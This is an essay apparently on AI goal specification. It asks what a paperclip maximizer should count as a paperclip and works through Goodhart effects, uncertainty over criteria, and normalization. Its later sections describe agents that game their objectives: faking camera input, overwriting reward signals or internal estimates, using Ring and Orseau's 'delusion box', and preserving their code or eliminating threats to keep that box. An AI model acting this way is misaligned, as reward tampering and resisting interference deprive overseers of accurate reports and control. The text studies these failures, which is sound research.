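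The test gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, because the simulation must also reproduce the organization in enough detail. For example, a cartoon of a calculator that always shows "12" isn't a calculator, even if being a calculator depends on organization alone.

Chalmers believes that having a mind is an organizational invariant, which is the controversial part of his view. Harnad (2012) replies in *The causal topography of cognition* that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. But neither thinks that a simulated plane really flies, so we can use the test on paperclips without deciding who is right about minds.

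### Virtual objects as data or as fiction

Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, holds that a virtual object is a digital object, a data structure inside a computer. This structure exists and has effects, since changing it changes what appears on the screen and what the program does next. On this view, a simulated paperclip is as real as a steel one, so we can't say it doesn't count as a paperclip because it isn't real, though it could still be a real thing of a different kind.

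Chalmers divides categories into two groups. A category is virtual-inclusive if its virtual versions are real members of it, as with calculators, and virtual-exclusive if they aren't, as with tigers. A category can move from one group to the other as usage changes. Most people would now say that someone who finishes an electronic copy of *Emma* has read a book, although "book" once meant something made of paper or parchment.

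Beisbart argues in *Virtual Realism* that if Chalmers is right about the cat in a virtual environment, the same should hold for objects in scientific simulations, such as simulated galaxies. A simulated paperclip that an engineer uses to study metal fatigue would then be as real as one in a game, even if nobody looks at a picture of it.

Fictionalists deny that virtual objects exist. McDonnell and Wildman (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, argue that neither a weak nor a strong version of realism is plausible, and defend an alternative based on the philosopher Kendall Walton's work. For Walton, a work of fiction is a prop that directs us to imagine certain things. For example, children playing in the woods agree that tree stumps are bears. If an unnoticed stump is behind a bush, then in the game there is a bear there, though really there is only a stump. On McDonnell and Wildman's view, the data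 and the display in virtual reality would likewise be props that direct us to imagine a paperclip.

Walton's example also shows that fictionalists can count the objects in a fiction. Three stumps make three bears in the game, and nobody has to invent that number. A fictionalist can accept that a simulation contains exactly forty paperclips "in the game" while denying that this adds to the number of paperclips. Chalmers disagrees with the fictionalist about what is in the computer, but he would reach the same total if "paperclip" is virtual-exclusive, because he would then classify the forty data structures as something else.

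In *Virtual Reality*, Juul makes a distinction that is more useful for someone writing a goal, between what a virtual world presents as fiction and the rules its programmers implemented. He argues that a virtual object never has all the functions and complexity of its non-virtual counterpart. A virtual calculator may have fictional keys, but it does real arithmetic. For a virtual paperclip, we would have to ask which of a paperclip's functions the programmers implemented. Many programs draw a clip that holds nothing, but in others the clip is a button that attaches a file to a message, which does keep two documents together.

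Champagne (2024) argues in *The Virtual Isn't Real* that a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger, and that the same applies to virtual things in general. If so, every category would be virtual-exclusive. He is surely right about the tiger, but something can belong to two kinds at once. For example, a calculator program is both software and a calculator. So showing that a simulated paperclip is a kind of data structure doesn't show that it isn't a paperclip.

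### From hurricanes to paperclips

Being a hurricane isn't an organizational invariant, because a hurricane needs moving air and water, and a weather model has only numbers representing them. Calculators, by contrast, have been built from gears, relays and silicon, because a device calculates if its keys, stored numbers and display affect one another in the right way. A detailed simulation of a calculator preserves those interactions, so it calculates too.

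A simulated chess game is nearly as easy to classify. People play chess by post and in their heads, so a game doesn't need physical pieces. A program that simulates two players choosing legal moves produces a chess game, unless a game requires players who want to win. If the program only replays the moves of an old championship match, it shows that game again and doesn't produce a new one.

Money is a harder case because a banknote's status as money depends mostly on shops accepting it and people expecting them to keep accepting it. Money can be digital, since most of it now consists of entries in banks' records. But if a student writes a program that simulates a bank and credits herself with a million dollars, she has no more money than before, because nobody will accept it. A simulation of an entire economy would also include simulated shopkeepers who take simulated coins. Whether those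 coins are money depends on whether simulated shopkeepers can really accept anything, which returns us to the dispute about minds.

A rule that requires steel wire excludes simulated paperclips. Under a functional criterion, the result depends on the function. If a paperclip is for holding sheets of paper together, and paper is made of plant fibers, then a simulated clip has no paper to hold, because simulated sheets aren't paper, just as the numbers in a weather model aren't rain. Searle, in an argument about computers, says that carburetors can be made of brass or steel because they are defined by a physical effect, and on this reading the same is true of paperclips.

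One could define a paperclip's function more broadly, as keeping documents together so that they are easy to separate again. Documents can be digital, and a simulated clip that binds readable pages in a virtual office really keeps them together, so it would pass Chalmers's test. But so would a computer folder or a file attached to an email. A function broad enough to admit the simulated clip for this reason also admits things that look and work nothing like a clip.

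One could try to exclude the folder by requiring a paperclip to have a springy part that pushes back when forced open, and so presses on whatever is between its loops. A good physics simulation has this causal organization, with numbers for the forces. So does a suitable electrical circuit. Engineers have long used circuits to imitate mechanical systems, because an inductor responds to voltage much as a mass responds to force, and a capacitor can act like a spring. A circuit with components for each short stretch of the wire and for the sheets could have the same causal organization as the simulated clip, and would then also count as a paperclip under this requirement.

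Few people would accept the circuit as a paperclip, probably because they can't see a paperclip in it. If that is why they prefer the simulation, they are relying on the picture on the screen, and a picture of a paperclip isn't a paperclip. This seems to be a good argument that the ordinary category of paperclips excludes virtual ones. It wouldn't apply to a company that builds virtual offices and asks its machine for paperclips, since that company may want the virtual clips that hold pages together in its product. The argument also doesn't show what an existing machine counts as a paperclip.

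### How many simulated paperclips there are

A designer who decides that simulated paperclips count still has to say how many there are when a simulation is stored as a file on a disk, when it is running, and when two computers run it through identical steps.

Chalmers's account of implementation gives one way to count. In his view, a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Let f be a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of the computation, and likewise for inputs and outputs. The computation has rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), which give the next state and the output for each state and input. The system implements it if, for every rule,

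if f(s) = S and f(i) = I, then s together with i reliably causes s′ and o′, where f(s′) = S′ and f(o′) = O′.

The magnetic patterns on a disk in a drawer encode the rules of the simulated clip, but they don't cause one another in the order the rules require. They would if somebody put the disk in a computer and pressed a key, but a spool of wire next to a bending machine would also become a paperclip if somebody pressed the button, and nobody counts it as one yet. The stored file therefore adds nothing to the count, and each computer running the program adds one.

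Bucchioni and Declos (2024), in *The Constitution of Virtual Objects*, would probably also leave the file out of the count. They hold that a digital object constitutes a virtual object only in favorable circumstances, somewhat as bronze constitutes a statue. A file that no program is reading presumably doesn't meet that condition. Other counting rules give different totals. The table assumes that each run loads its own copy of the data into memory.

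| What the rule counts | File on a disk | File and one run | File and two identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems running the simulation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Data structures, on disk or in memory | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Different simulations that are running | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Different designs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These rules differ in whether they count particular things or types of thing. The word "clip" printed twice on a page is two words if we count particular things and one if we count types. We automatically count steel paperclips as particular things, so two identical clips from the same mold are two paperclips. Consistency is a reason to count simulated clips the same way, so that two identical runs give two. But people often count digital things by type, as when they count a manuscript and its five backups as one novel.

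Counting the systems that run a simulation isn't straightforward either. Some spacecraft carry several computers that run the same program in step and outvote any one that makes an error. If three such computers run a simulated clip, each implements the simulation, and the whole arrangement, with its voting circuit, arguably implements it once more, so the count could be one, three or four. Chalmers acknowledges that a single machine implements many computations, since any system that implements a complex computation also implements simpler ones. A detailed simulation of a clip could therefore contain a cruder simulation of it. The designer needs something like Lewis's rule for overlapping collections of atoms, so that the AI doesn't count both.

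A program can also report a number of paperclips without simulating any. In *Universal Paperclips*, Frank Lantz's 2017 browser game, the player directs an artificial intelligence that makes astronomical quantities of them. The game mostly keeps a running total instead of simulating each clip, so a rule that counts data structures would have a single number in memory to count, however large the total. Chalmers later wrote *The Virtual as the Digital* partly to clarify what digital objects and data structures are, in response to critics including Beisbart, Juul, and McDonnell and Wildman. A designer whose goal refers to such objects would need to define them just as clearly before the machine could count them.

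### Whether every wall contains simulated paperclips

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which systems run which programs. Searle denied this in a lecture from around 1990, published online as Searle (2002), *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He argues that, under the standard definition, something is a computer if we can treat its physical states as zeros and ones and its changes as steps in a program, and that we can treat anything this way. He says the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor, and that a large enough wall runs every other program too.

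The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a related argument in 1988. Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, summarizes the shared conclusion as the claim that every physical system implements every computation. For example, suppose a simulated clip opens, closes, opens and closes again over four seconds, while the molecules of a wall go through four different arrangements, w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄. If we map w₁ and w₃ to "open" and w₂ and w₄ to "closed", the wall goes through the same sequence as the clip.

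If this were enough, every wall, rock and bucket of water would already contain as many simulated paperclips as anyone could describe. A maximizer of simulated paperclips could do nothing to change the total, so it would have no reason to prefer a computer that runs the simulation to one that is switched off.

Chalmers replies that the mapping covers only what actually happened. A simulated clip must also be one that would have responded correctly to other inputs. If a user had pulled too hard at the second step, for example, the loop would have stayed bent. For the wall to implement the simulation, the arrangement w₂ together with some physical input would have to reliably cause an arrangement that the mapping labels "bent". The four-second mapping gives us no reason to expect this.

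Chalmers also requires the parts of a complex computation to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. A simulation with 1,000 elements, each with 10 possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and each must lead to the right next state. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy all these conditions at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. That estimate doesn't cover a critic who chooses the mapping after studying the wall. Chalmers admits that nobody can prove the wall doesn't implement the computation, since we don't know the ultimate constituents of matter, but he thinks anyone who claims it does would need a remarkably strong argument.

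Searle partly anticipated this answer. He accepted that a stricter definition, requiring causal relations between a program's states, could probably rule out the conclusion that the wall runs every program. His deeper objection was that computation is never part of the physics. A physical state is a computational state only because somebody has assigned it a role, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone says about it. Chalmers disagrees. He thinks that once we have specified a computation, whether a system implements it is an objective matter.

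Even if Searle is right that somebody has to assign the roles, a designer can avoid part of this dispute by assigning them in advance. She could specify which voltages in which kind of chip represent the clip's position and the force on it, and the machine would then count the systems that fit her assignment. She can't safely leave the assignment to the machine, with a goal such as "maximize the things that could be interpreted as paperclip simulations", because the wall would then qualify under some interpretation.

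### Abstract shapes

If the shape of a paperclip exists at all, it can exist without any wire, ink or computer. In geometry, the shape is a curve that gives a point in space for each distance along the wire. Philosophers who believe in abstract objects think such curves exist outside space and time, and would exist even if nobody had ever bent a wire. Other philosophers think there are no such things, but they can agree that factories don't make them.

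A maximizer of abstract paperclip shapes therefore has nothing to do. If the number of such shapes is some constant c, every action a leads to the same total:

U(a) = c

Bending a wire into the shape, drawing it or writing down its equation adds a physical thing but doesn't change the number of shapes. No action is better than any other under this goal, so the goal gives the machine no reason to build factories or keep itself running.

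Including abstract shapes by mistake in a goal that also counts steel paperclips can make every action score the same. If V(a) is the number of clip-seconds of steel paperclips that follow from action a, and c is the constant amount the abstract shapes add, the combined goal is U(a) = V(a) + c. For any finite c, the machine ranks its actions as it did before, since every action's score rises by the same amount. But there are infinitely many curves in the shape of a paperclip, because the wire could be 10 cm long, or 10.1, or any length in between, so c is infinite. A steel clip that lasts an hour then adds 3,600 to an infinite total and leaves it infinite, and an action that makes a million steel clips scores the same as one that makes none.

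Designs may differ from shapes. Some philosophers hold that symphonies and novels are abstract, yet that composers and novelists bring them into existence. A paperclip design could likewise begin to exist when somebody first works it out. If the goal counted designs, the machine could then add to the total by working out new ones, but its programmer would need a rule for when two designs are the same. Without one, it would be unclear whether making a clip's wire one micrometer longer produces a new design.

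## Why a maximizer prefers the cheapest thing that counts

A person who orders paperclips doesn't need to decide whether a stored description of a paperclip counts as one, because no stationer will deliver a description instead. But a maximizer makes as many paperclips as its resources allow, so if its definition of a paperclip includes something that takes far fewer resources to make than a steel clip, it may make only that.

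Human organizations can behave similarly. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on LessWrong, repeats a story about a Soviet factory graded on how many shoes it produced. The factory made large numbers of tiny, useless shoes, which counted as much as wearable ones and presumably took less material.

Suppose a machine has a fixed amount R of some resource, and its rule admits k kinds of thing. Each thing of kind i uses cᵢ of the resource, and the machine makes nᵢ of them. It has to maximize

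n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ, subject to c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + cₖnₖ ≤ R.

If the machine has R units of resources and the kind that needs the fewest takes c units per instance, it can make at most R/c instances, and only by using all its resources on that kind. It then makes none of the other kinds, however typical they are. A rule that matches the English word in every case but one can therefore lead to a world with no ordinary paperclips, if that one case needs the fewest resources. This assumes that every instance adds the same amount to the total and that the resources needed per instance stay constant. If that kind took more resources as the machine made more of it, the machine would eventually turn to the kind that needed the next fewest.

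### Steel clips and stored descriptions

A steel paperclip weighs about 1 gram. Suppose the rule also counts each stored copy of any one-kilobyte description of a paperclip. Feynman's *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960) gives a way to estimate how little such a copy could weigh. He imagined storing information as tiny spots of two different metals, and conservatively allowed a cube of 5 × 5 × 5 atoms for each bit so that diffusion wouldn't destroy the record. Rounding this to 100 atoms per bit, he estimated that all the world's books would fit into a barely visible speck of dust.

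A kilobyte is 8,000 bits. If an atom weighs 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, as a carbon atom does, the record weighs

8,000 × 100 × 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg = 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ kg.

The material for one steel clip would therefore make about 6 × 10¹⁶ records. The assumptions behind this figure are only illustrative, and they count mass but ignore the energy, time and equipment needed to arrange the atoms. Even with existing technology, though, the same mass makes far more records than clips. A memory card that weighs a quarter of a gram can hold a terabyte, so a gram of such cards holds about four billion records.

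### An agent that is unsure whether records count

Suppose the agent is certain that steel clips count but assigns a subjective probability of p to the claim that records count too. With one gram of material, it can make either one steel clip or about 6 × 10¹⁶ records, which have an expected paperclip count of about 6 × 10¹⁶ × p. If it maximizes the expected count, it switches to records once p exceeds about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 56 times in a row.

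Armstrong (2019) describes the general pattern in *When Goodharting is optimal*. Suppose an agent is unsure which of several reward functions is correct, and maximizes their probability-weighted sum. It will put its effort into the ones that are easy to optimize and not too unlikely. Armstrong doesn't think this is always a mistake. In his example, a robot earns a reward for each turn it spends in the correct one of two squares, and it is 50.1% confident that the correct square is the left one. It does best to stay on the left forever, because moving back and forth wastes turns. But his two squares are equally easy to reach, whereas records are much easier to make than steel clips.

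Greaves and Ord describe a similar effect in population ethics in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. They consider someone who is unsure how to value populations of different sizes but gives some credence to the Total View, on which a population's value is the sum of everyone's well-being. They show that, when enough lives are at stake, maximizing expected moral value favors the option that ranks higher on the Total View or a close relative of it, which they say "overpowers" its rivals even if the person thinks that view is very unlikely to be true.

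Greaves and Ord answer the objection that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. They argue that a natural unit is sometimes available, because two theories can agree about the nature of value and disagree only about what has it. The paperclip criteria fit this description well. A steel clip is worth one under both criteria, which differ only in whether a record is also worth one.

An uncertain agent could also try to find out which criterion is correct. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah argues that an agent that can learn about the true reward function almost always does worse if it optimizes its current best guess instead. A paperclip maximizer would therefore have good reason to ask its designers whether records count. But if they said no, the chance that they had misspoken or that the machine had misunderstood them would surely still exceed 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so it would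 make records anyway.

### Smaller clips and shorter lives

If the rule doesn't specify a size, a physical clip can be lighter than the kilobyte record. A clip of 1,000 atoms would be 800 times lighter if its atoms weighed the same as the record's, and about 170 times lighter if they were iron. The machine would then make molecular clips, much like the squiggles in the Alignment Forum's version of the story, and whether records count would no longer matter. It could matter again if the rule also set no minimum length for a description, because a record of fewer than ten bits would be lighter still.

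Designers might not specify a paperclip's size because every clip they had seen fit in a hand. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) discusses a related result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who formalized the idea that leaving some of our preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI uses its resources optimally.

Under LessWrong's utility function, though, a clip's contribution also depends on how long it lasts, and tiny clips may break quickly. One critic of the thought experiment sees this as the main difficulty. Displacing a single atom would destroy a clip made of wire one atom wide. A planet-sized clip would melt at its core, and enough ordinary clips would eventually collect into a body of that size. The critic concludes that nobody could maximize paperclips, so we can learn nothing about reality from the thought experiment.

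The conclusion doesn't follow, because a limit on how large, small or durable clips can be only determines what the maximum is. If making more clips would cause a pile to collapse, the machine does better to stop or to spread the clips out. The critic also switches between maximizing the number of clips and maximizing the amount of matter in the shape of a clip. An island-sized clip contains far more matter than a clip on a desk, but it still adds only one to the number of clips.

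Steel would be the better choice only if the alternatives broke extremely quickly. If the machine can't reuse the material of broken clips, each kilogram yields d/m clip-seconds, where d is a clip's lifetime in seconds and m is its mass in kilograms. The table shows how long the alternatives must last to match a steel clip that lasts a billion years.

| Instance | Number per gram | Lifetime needed to match steel |
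|---|---|---|
| Steel clip | 1 | 1 billion years |
| Description on a memory card | 4 × 10⁹ | About 3 months |
| Description at 100 atoms a bit | 6 × 10¹⁶ | About half a second |
| Clip of 1,000 carbon atoms | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Less than a thousandth of a second |

The critic is right that a larger clip can be better than the smallest possible one. Extra atoms are worth adding if they increase the clip's lifetime by a larger factor than its mass. If a thicker wire weighed three times as much and lasted a thousand times as long, the machine would use it. If the machine can recast broken clips, durability matters mainly because recasting takes energy.

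Energy also changes the comparison for simulations, if they count only while running. Making a gram of steel takes roughly 20,000 joules, which a computer drawing one watt to simulate one clip uses in about five and a half hours. If energy is the scarce resource, a steel clip that lasts longer than this yields more clip-seconds per joule than the simulation. Stored descriptions need little or no power, so they keep their advantage.

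### The connection with extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In one of these, extremal Goodhart, selecting for a high score leads to situations where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds.

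Suppose the designers want only steel clips, the machine's rule also counts records, and the machine has one kilogram of material. It makes s steel clips and r records. Using Manheim and Garrabrant's letters, the designers' goal is G = s and the machine's metric is M = s + r. An ordinary factory makes no records, so the designers have only ever seen M = G. But a kilogram makes at most 1,000 steel clips, so any higher score requires records. The limit on mass is

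0.001s + (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰)r ≤ 1.

Substituting M − s for r gives the largest number of steel clips compatible with a score of 1,000 or more:

G ≤ (1 − 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ M) / (0.001 − 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰).

The designers can still have all 1,000 steel clips when M = 1,000, but they have none at the highest possible score, about 6 × 10¹⁹. Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model of such a change, in which G = M + x up to some threshold and G = M + y above it. Here the threshold is 1,000 and x is zero, but above the threshold the gap between G and M grows with M instead of staying fixed.

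*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as hard to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as a system scales up. The paperclip case has a sharp change in one respect, since every instance beyond the thousandth must be a record. But the designers lose very little at first, because a billion records weigh so little that the machine could make them by giving up a single steel clip. The serious loss comes when the machine pushes the score all the way to its maximum.

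Optimizing a measure harder doesn't always harm the true goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed at its extremes. In the example, the discrepancy can be enormous, and raising the score does harm because the records use up material that could be made into steel clips. If the machine could make records only from material unsuitable for clips, making them would be useless but not harmful.

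### Diminishing returns and caps

A designer could try to avoid this by making each additional paperclip worth less than the last. If the agent is certain that records count, setting its utility to the logarithm of the total doesn't change its choice, because the logarithm is highest when the total is highest. Diminishing returns make a difference if they apply separately to each kind of paperclip, or if the agent is uncertain whether records count.

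For example, suppose the uncertain agent has a kilogram of material and spends a fraction f of it on records. With logarithmic utility, its expected utility is very nearly

(1 − p) log(1 − f) + p log f + a constant,

which is highest when f = p. An agent with 1% credence that records count would therefore use 1% of its material for them and still make 990 steel clips. Armstrong finds a similar effect in his robot example. If the reward for each further turn in a square falls even slightly, the best policy is to keep returning to both squares, provided that the robot gives each some credence.

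A cap can work better still. If utility stops rising at 1,000 paperclips, an agent unsure whether records count will choose steel clips, because they are certain to reach the cap. But with a cap of one million, it would make 999 steel clips and make up the rest with records once its credence that records count exceeded about one in a million. The cap gives full protection only if the agent can make enough undisputed paperclips to reach it. An agent that is certain records count would still have no reason to prefer steel.

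### Putting rival criteria on the same scale

Another reply is that a criterion shouldn't gain influence just because it counts more things. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* develops this idea for moral theories as "equal say", which means that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on a decision. Otherwise, a theory with a credence of one in a million could determine nearly every choice if it assigned enormous stakes to each one.

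The simplest method, range normalization, makes the distance between the best and worst options the same for every theory. In the paperclip case, the steel-only count ranges from 0 to 1,000, and the count that includes records ranges from 0 to about 6 × 10¹⁹. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, making only steel scores 1 on the first criterion and almost 0 on the second, while making only records scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The agent now switches to records when its credence in the second criterion exceeds one half, instead of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

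Unfortunately, that threshold depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose it could also throw a billion existing steel clips into the sun. It would never choose this, because the result is bad on both criteria, but having the option makes the steel-only range about a million times wider. A thousand new steel clips become a tiny part of that range, while the range that includes records hardly changes. The threshold therefore falls from one half to about one in a million.

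*Statistical normalization methods* instead favors equalizing the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's values are spread, across all the decisions an agent might face. Normalizing each decision separately can produce cycles, in which the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The broader method avoids these cycles but is much harder to apply. Another objection to it, from Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, is that variance normalization can prescribe a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory to which the agent gives any credence.

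Normalization also discards the natural unit that made the paperclip criteria comparable. If records are paperclips, 10¹⁶ of them are worth 10¹⁶ steel clips, and the agent is wrong to scale them down. So normalization seems easier to defend as a safeguard for the designers than as an account of what the criteria imply.

It can also encourage compromises. Armstrong notes that concentrating on one reward function does less damage when some options do well on several. A steel clip could store records in the arrangement of its own atoms, much as Feynman proposed doing with two metals. If this didn't weaken the clip, a gram of mostly iron could hold about 10¹⁶ records and still grip paper. With range normalization, the agent would prefer these clips to records alone until its credence that records count reached about 56%.

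### Agents that are certain what counts

An agent that is certain its rule excludes records makes none, no matter how many would fit in a gram. This certainty defeats the argument from tiny credences, but the argument from resource use still applies because the agent still looks for the qualifying object that takes the fewest resources to make.

A program can also behave like an uncertain agent without representing any uncertainty. Suppose it scores each object by how clearly the object is a paperclip, and tries to maximize the total. A steel clip might score almost 1 and a record 10⁻¹². A gram of records would add about 60,000 to the total, and rounding wouldn't remove such small scores, because ordinary computer arithmetic can represent numbers far smaller than 10⁻¹². A programmer could exclude these records by counting only objects that score above 0.5. The program would then look for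 the object that scores just above 0.5 and takes the fewest resources to make.

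## Goals about camera images and goals about what causes them

A program that scores objects by how clearly they are paperclips needs information about those objects, usually from a sensor. Suppose a camera hangs over a tray and turns the light reflected from a steel clip into pixels. The program uses the pixels to estimate how many clips are on the tray, and a training process may then reward it based on that estimate. In normal operation, adding a clip changes the light, the pixels, the estimate and the reward together. A goal about any of them would lead to the same behavior until the program found a way to interfere partway along this causal chain.

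| What the goal is about | How an agent could satisfy it without a steel clip |
|---|---|
| The clip on the tray | It couldn't |
| The light entering the lens | Hold a photograph of a clip in front of the camera |
| The pixels | Replace the camera's signal with a stored image |
| The agent's estimate | Write a larger number into its own memory |
| The reward | Write a larger number into the reward channel |

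A trick that satisfies one of these goals usually also satisfies the goals below it in the table, because each stage gets its input from the one before. The exception is when a later stage corrects for the trick. For example, an agent that remembers holding up the photograph can leave it out of its estimate.

### Why AIXI would settle for pictures of diamonds

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. Nobody can build it, because no computer could carry out its calculations. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation, which includes a reward. It treats every program that would have produced its observations so far, given its actions, as a hypothesis about the environment. Shorter programs get more weight, so the prior probability of a history h is

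ξ(h) = the sum of 2^(−|q|) over all programs q that reproduce h,

where |q| is the length of q in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore counts about a thousand times as much. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

Suppose we want AIXI to make diamonds instead of collecting rewards. Diamond looks easier to define than a paperclip, since we can measure it by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But AIXI's hypotheses can be any programs at all, and we only know what their outputs mean. If AIXI has a webcam, those outputs are predictions of the webcam's signal. A successful program may contain an accurate simulation of every atom in the room, but it could store those atoms in any format, so there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. (A fixed format that listed atoms would cause trouble of its own if the agent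 discovered that atoms have parts.)

A designer can still define a goal in terms of the webcam's signal, for example with a program that recognizes diamonds in its images. AIXI might then build a device that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. It would be pursuing its original goal, which was about pictures.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) examines what agents like AIXI would do if they could alter their own observations. It places a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. The agent sends the box a program d, the environment produces an observation e, and the agent receives d(e). At first, the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it so that the camera seems to show a tray full of clips, whatever is on the tray.

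They compared four agents that reason in the same way but have different utility functions. The reinforcement-learning agent values the reward in its observations, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward whenever there was no box. It therefore uses the box once

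P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the agent has to be more than two-thirds confident that the box exists, and it can become nearly certain by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility only once, when its observations meet some condition, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose making a paperclip would take thirteen steps, but three false observations from the box would also meet the condition. The box is the better choice once P exceeds 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to output something monotonous.

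Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, won't use the box consistently. This agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some future time, so it looks for observations it would have thought improbable. A box that runs the agent's own program can't teach it much and blocks the signal from the more complicated environment beyond. Ring and Orseau support their results with arguments but don't present them as theorems, and the argument here is about a version of the agent that already knows its environment.

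The knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is also defined on its history of observations. It prefers observing the world to using the box because the world is a better source of surprises, not because it values anything in the world. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes its goal as simply exploring its world completely. An owner who wants paperclips can't use such an agent, since it might learn as much from melting clips as from making them.

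Agents that delude themselves may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best possible reinforcement-learning agent would behave exactly like an agent whose only goal was to preserve its own code. The goal-seeking agent might first hide, negotiate or eliminate threats so that it could use the delusion box safely. A machine whose only goal was to look at a picture of paperclips could therefore be dangerous to anyone who tried to take the picture away.

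### Evaluating the goal on the world model

In an online exchange about paperclip maximizers, one participant asked how a program could tell real input that makes it perceive paperclips from fake input that does the same. Another answered with the example of a chess program that watches a board through a camera. The program has a button that replaces the video feed with a picture of a winning position. It keeps an estimate of the real position in an array and has rules for how the camera image depends on the board and the button.

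If the program's goal is to receive an image of a winning position, it presses the button. If its goal is to have a winning position on the board, it uses its model to predict how each action would change the board. Moving a knight changes both the board and the image. Pressing the button changes only the image, so it brings the program no closer to winning and hides the opponent's replies.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a general version of this repair. He was responding to Ring and Orseau and to Daniel Dewey, who had argued that agents rewarded by humans would alter their environments to get rewards whether or not they did what the humans wanted. Hibbard's agent calculates utility in two steps. It first finds the most probable model q₀ of its environment, given its history h of actions and observations:

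q₀ = the model q that maximizes P(h | q) × ρ(q),

where ρ(q) is the model's prior probability. It then considers the sequences z of hidden states that the model might have gone through, and averages their utilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z), summed over all z.

In the chess example, z is the series of positions on the real board. Suppose the program thinks it has a 30% chance of winning, and then the camera shows a win. If the program hasn't pressed the button, the probability that it has really won might rise to 99%. If it has pressed the button, the camera would show a win whether or not it had won, so the probability stays at 30%. With a utility of 1 for winning, the two histories are worth 0.99 and 0.3, although their images are identical. A utility function that depends only on observations would give them the same value. Hibbard's also depends on the agent's actions, which is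 why he says his result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's.

He demonstrates the idea with a small artificial environment. Three true-or-false variables change according to fixed rules, except that one of them has a 1% chance at each step of taking the wrong value. The agent can observe two of the variables and gets one unit of utility each time it correctly guesses the third. The third is a latent variable, a quantity in a model that the agent must infer from observations. The agent can also replace its two observations with any values it likes. If it did so permanently, its guesses would eventually be no better than chance, so it leaves its observations alone.

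Hibbard acknowledges that he offers examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. His argument also depends on an unpredictable environment. Without the 1% chance of a wrong value, an agent that had learned the rules could guess correctly forever without observing anything, and would have no reason to prefer true observations to false ones.

### Goals about the agent's own estimate

The participant who asked about fake input wasn't convinced by the chess example. He asked how someone could program a machine to want real paperclips instead of the perception of getting them. A machine can only act on its own estimate of the board, so it might seem that it can care only about that estimate.

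This confuses using an estimate with having a goal about it. Suppose the chess program can overwrite its array with a winning position. Its current model predicts that the board would stay the same and the array would no longer match it. A program that ranks actions by the predicted board gains nothing by overwriting the array, but one that ranks them by what the array will contain overwrites it. The commenter who proposed the chess example described the aim as getting the "internal representation" into a winning position, which could describe either program, though he added that the program must keep updating the array to match the board.

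*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly distinguishes the inner state of the world from any self-delusion that distorts the agent's reward signal. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to delude itself. But a utility function can also depend on the distorted signal, and the agent then gets the highest utility from a delusion that fixes the signal at 1, which it can prefer even while knowing that the signal is false.

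The same commenter suggested teaching the chess program the right goal by rewarding it in training for games it had actually won, not just for seeing winning positions. That works if the trainers can see the real board. If they watch through the same camera, a program that presses the button would get the same rewards as one that wins.

### Rejecting a false feed doesn't exclude pictures

Hibbard explains his approach with the example of his dogs. When they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants them to actually be happy, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about them. Films also show him things that aren't there. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he again explains that films update his model of make-believe worlds, which plays a very different role in his motives from his model of the real world.

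That works for Hibbard because he doesn't want there to be more dogs in films. Someone who did want that could understand just as well that films are make-believe, and would still fund a film about dogs. Similarly, an agent can accurately model photographs of paperclips as flat pieces of paper and still have a goal that counts them as paperclips.

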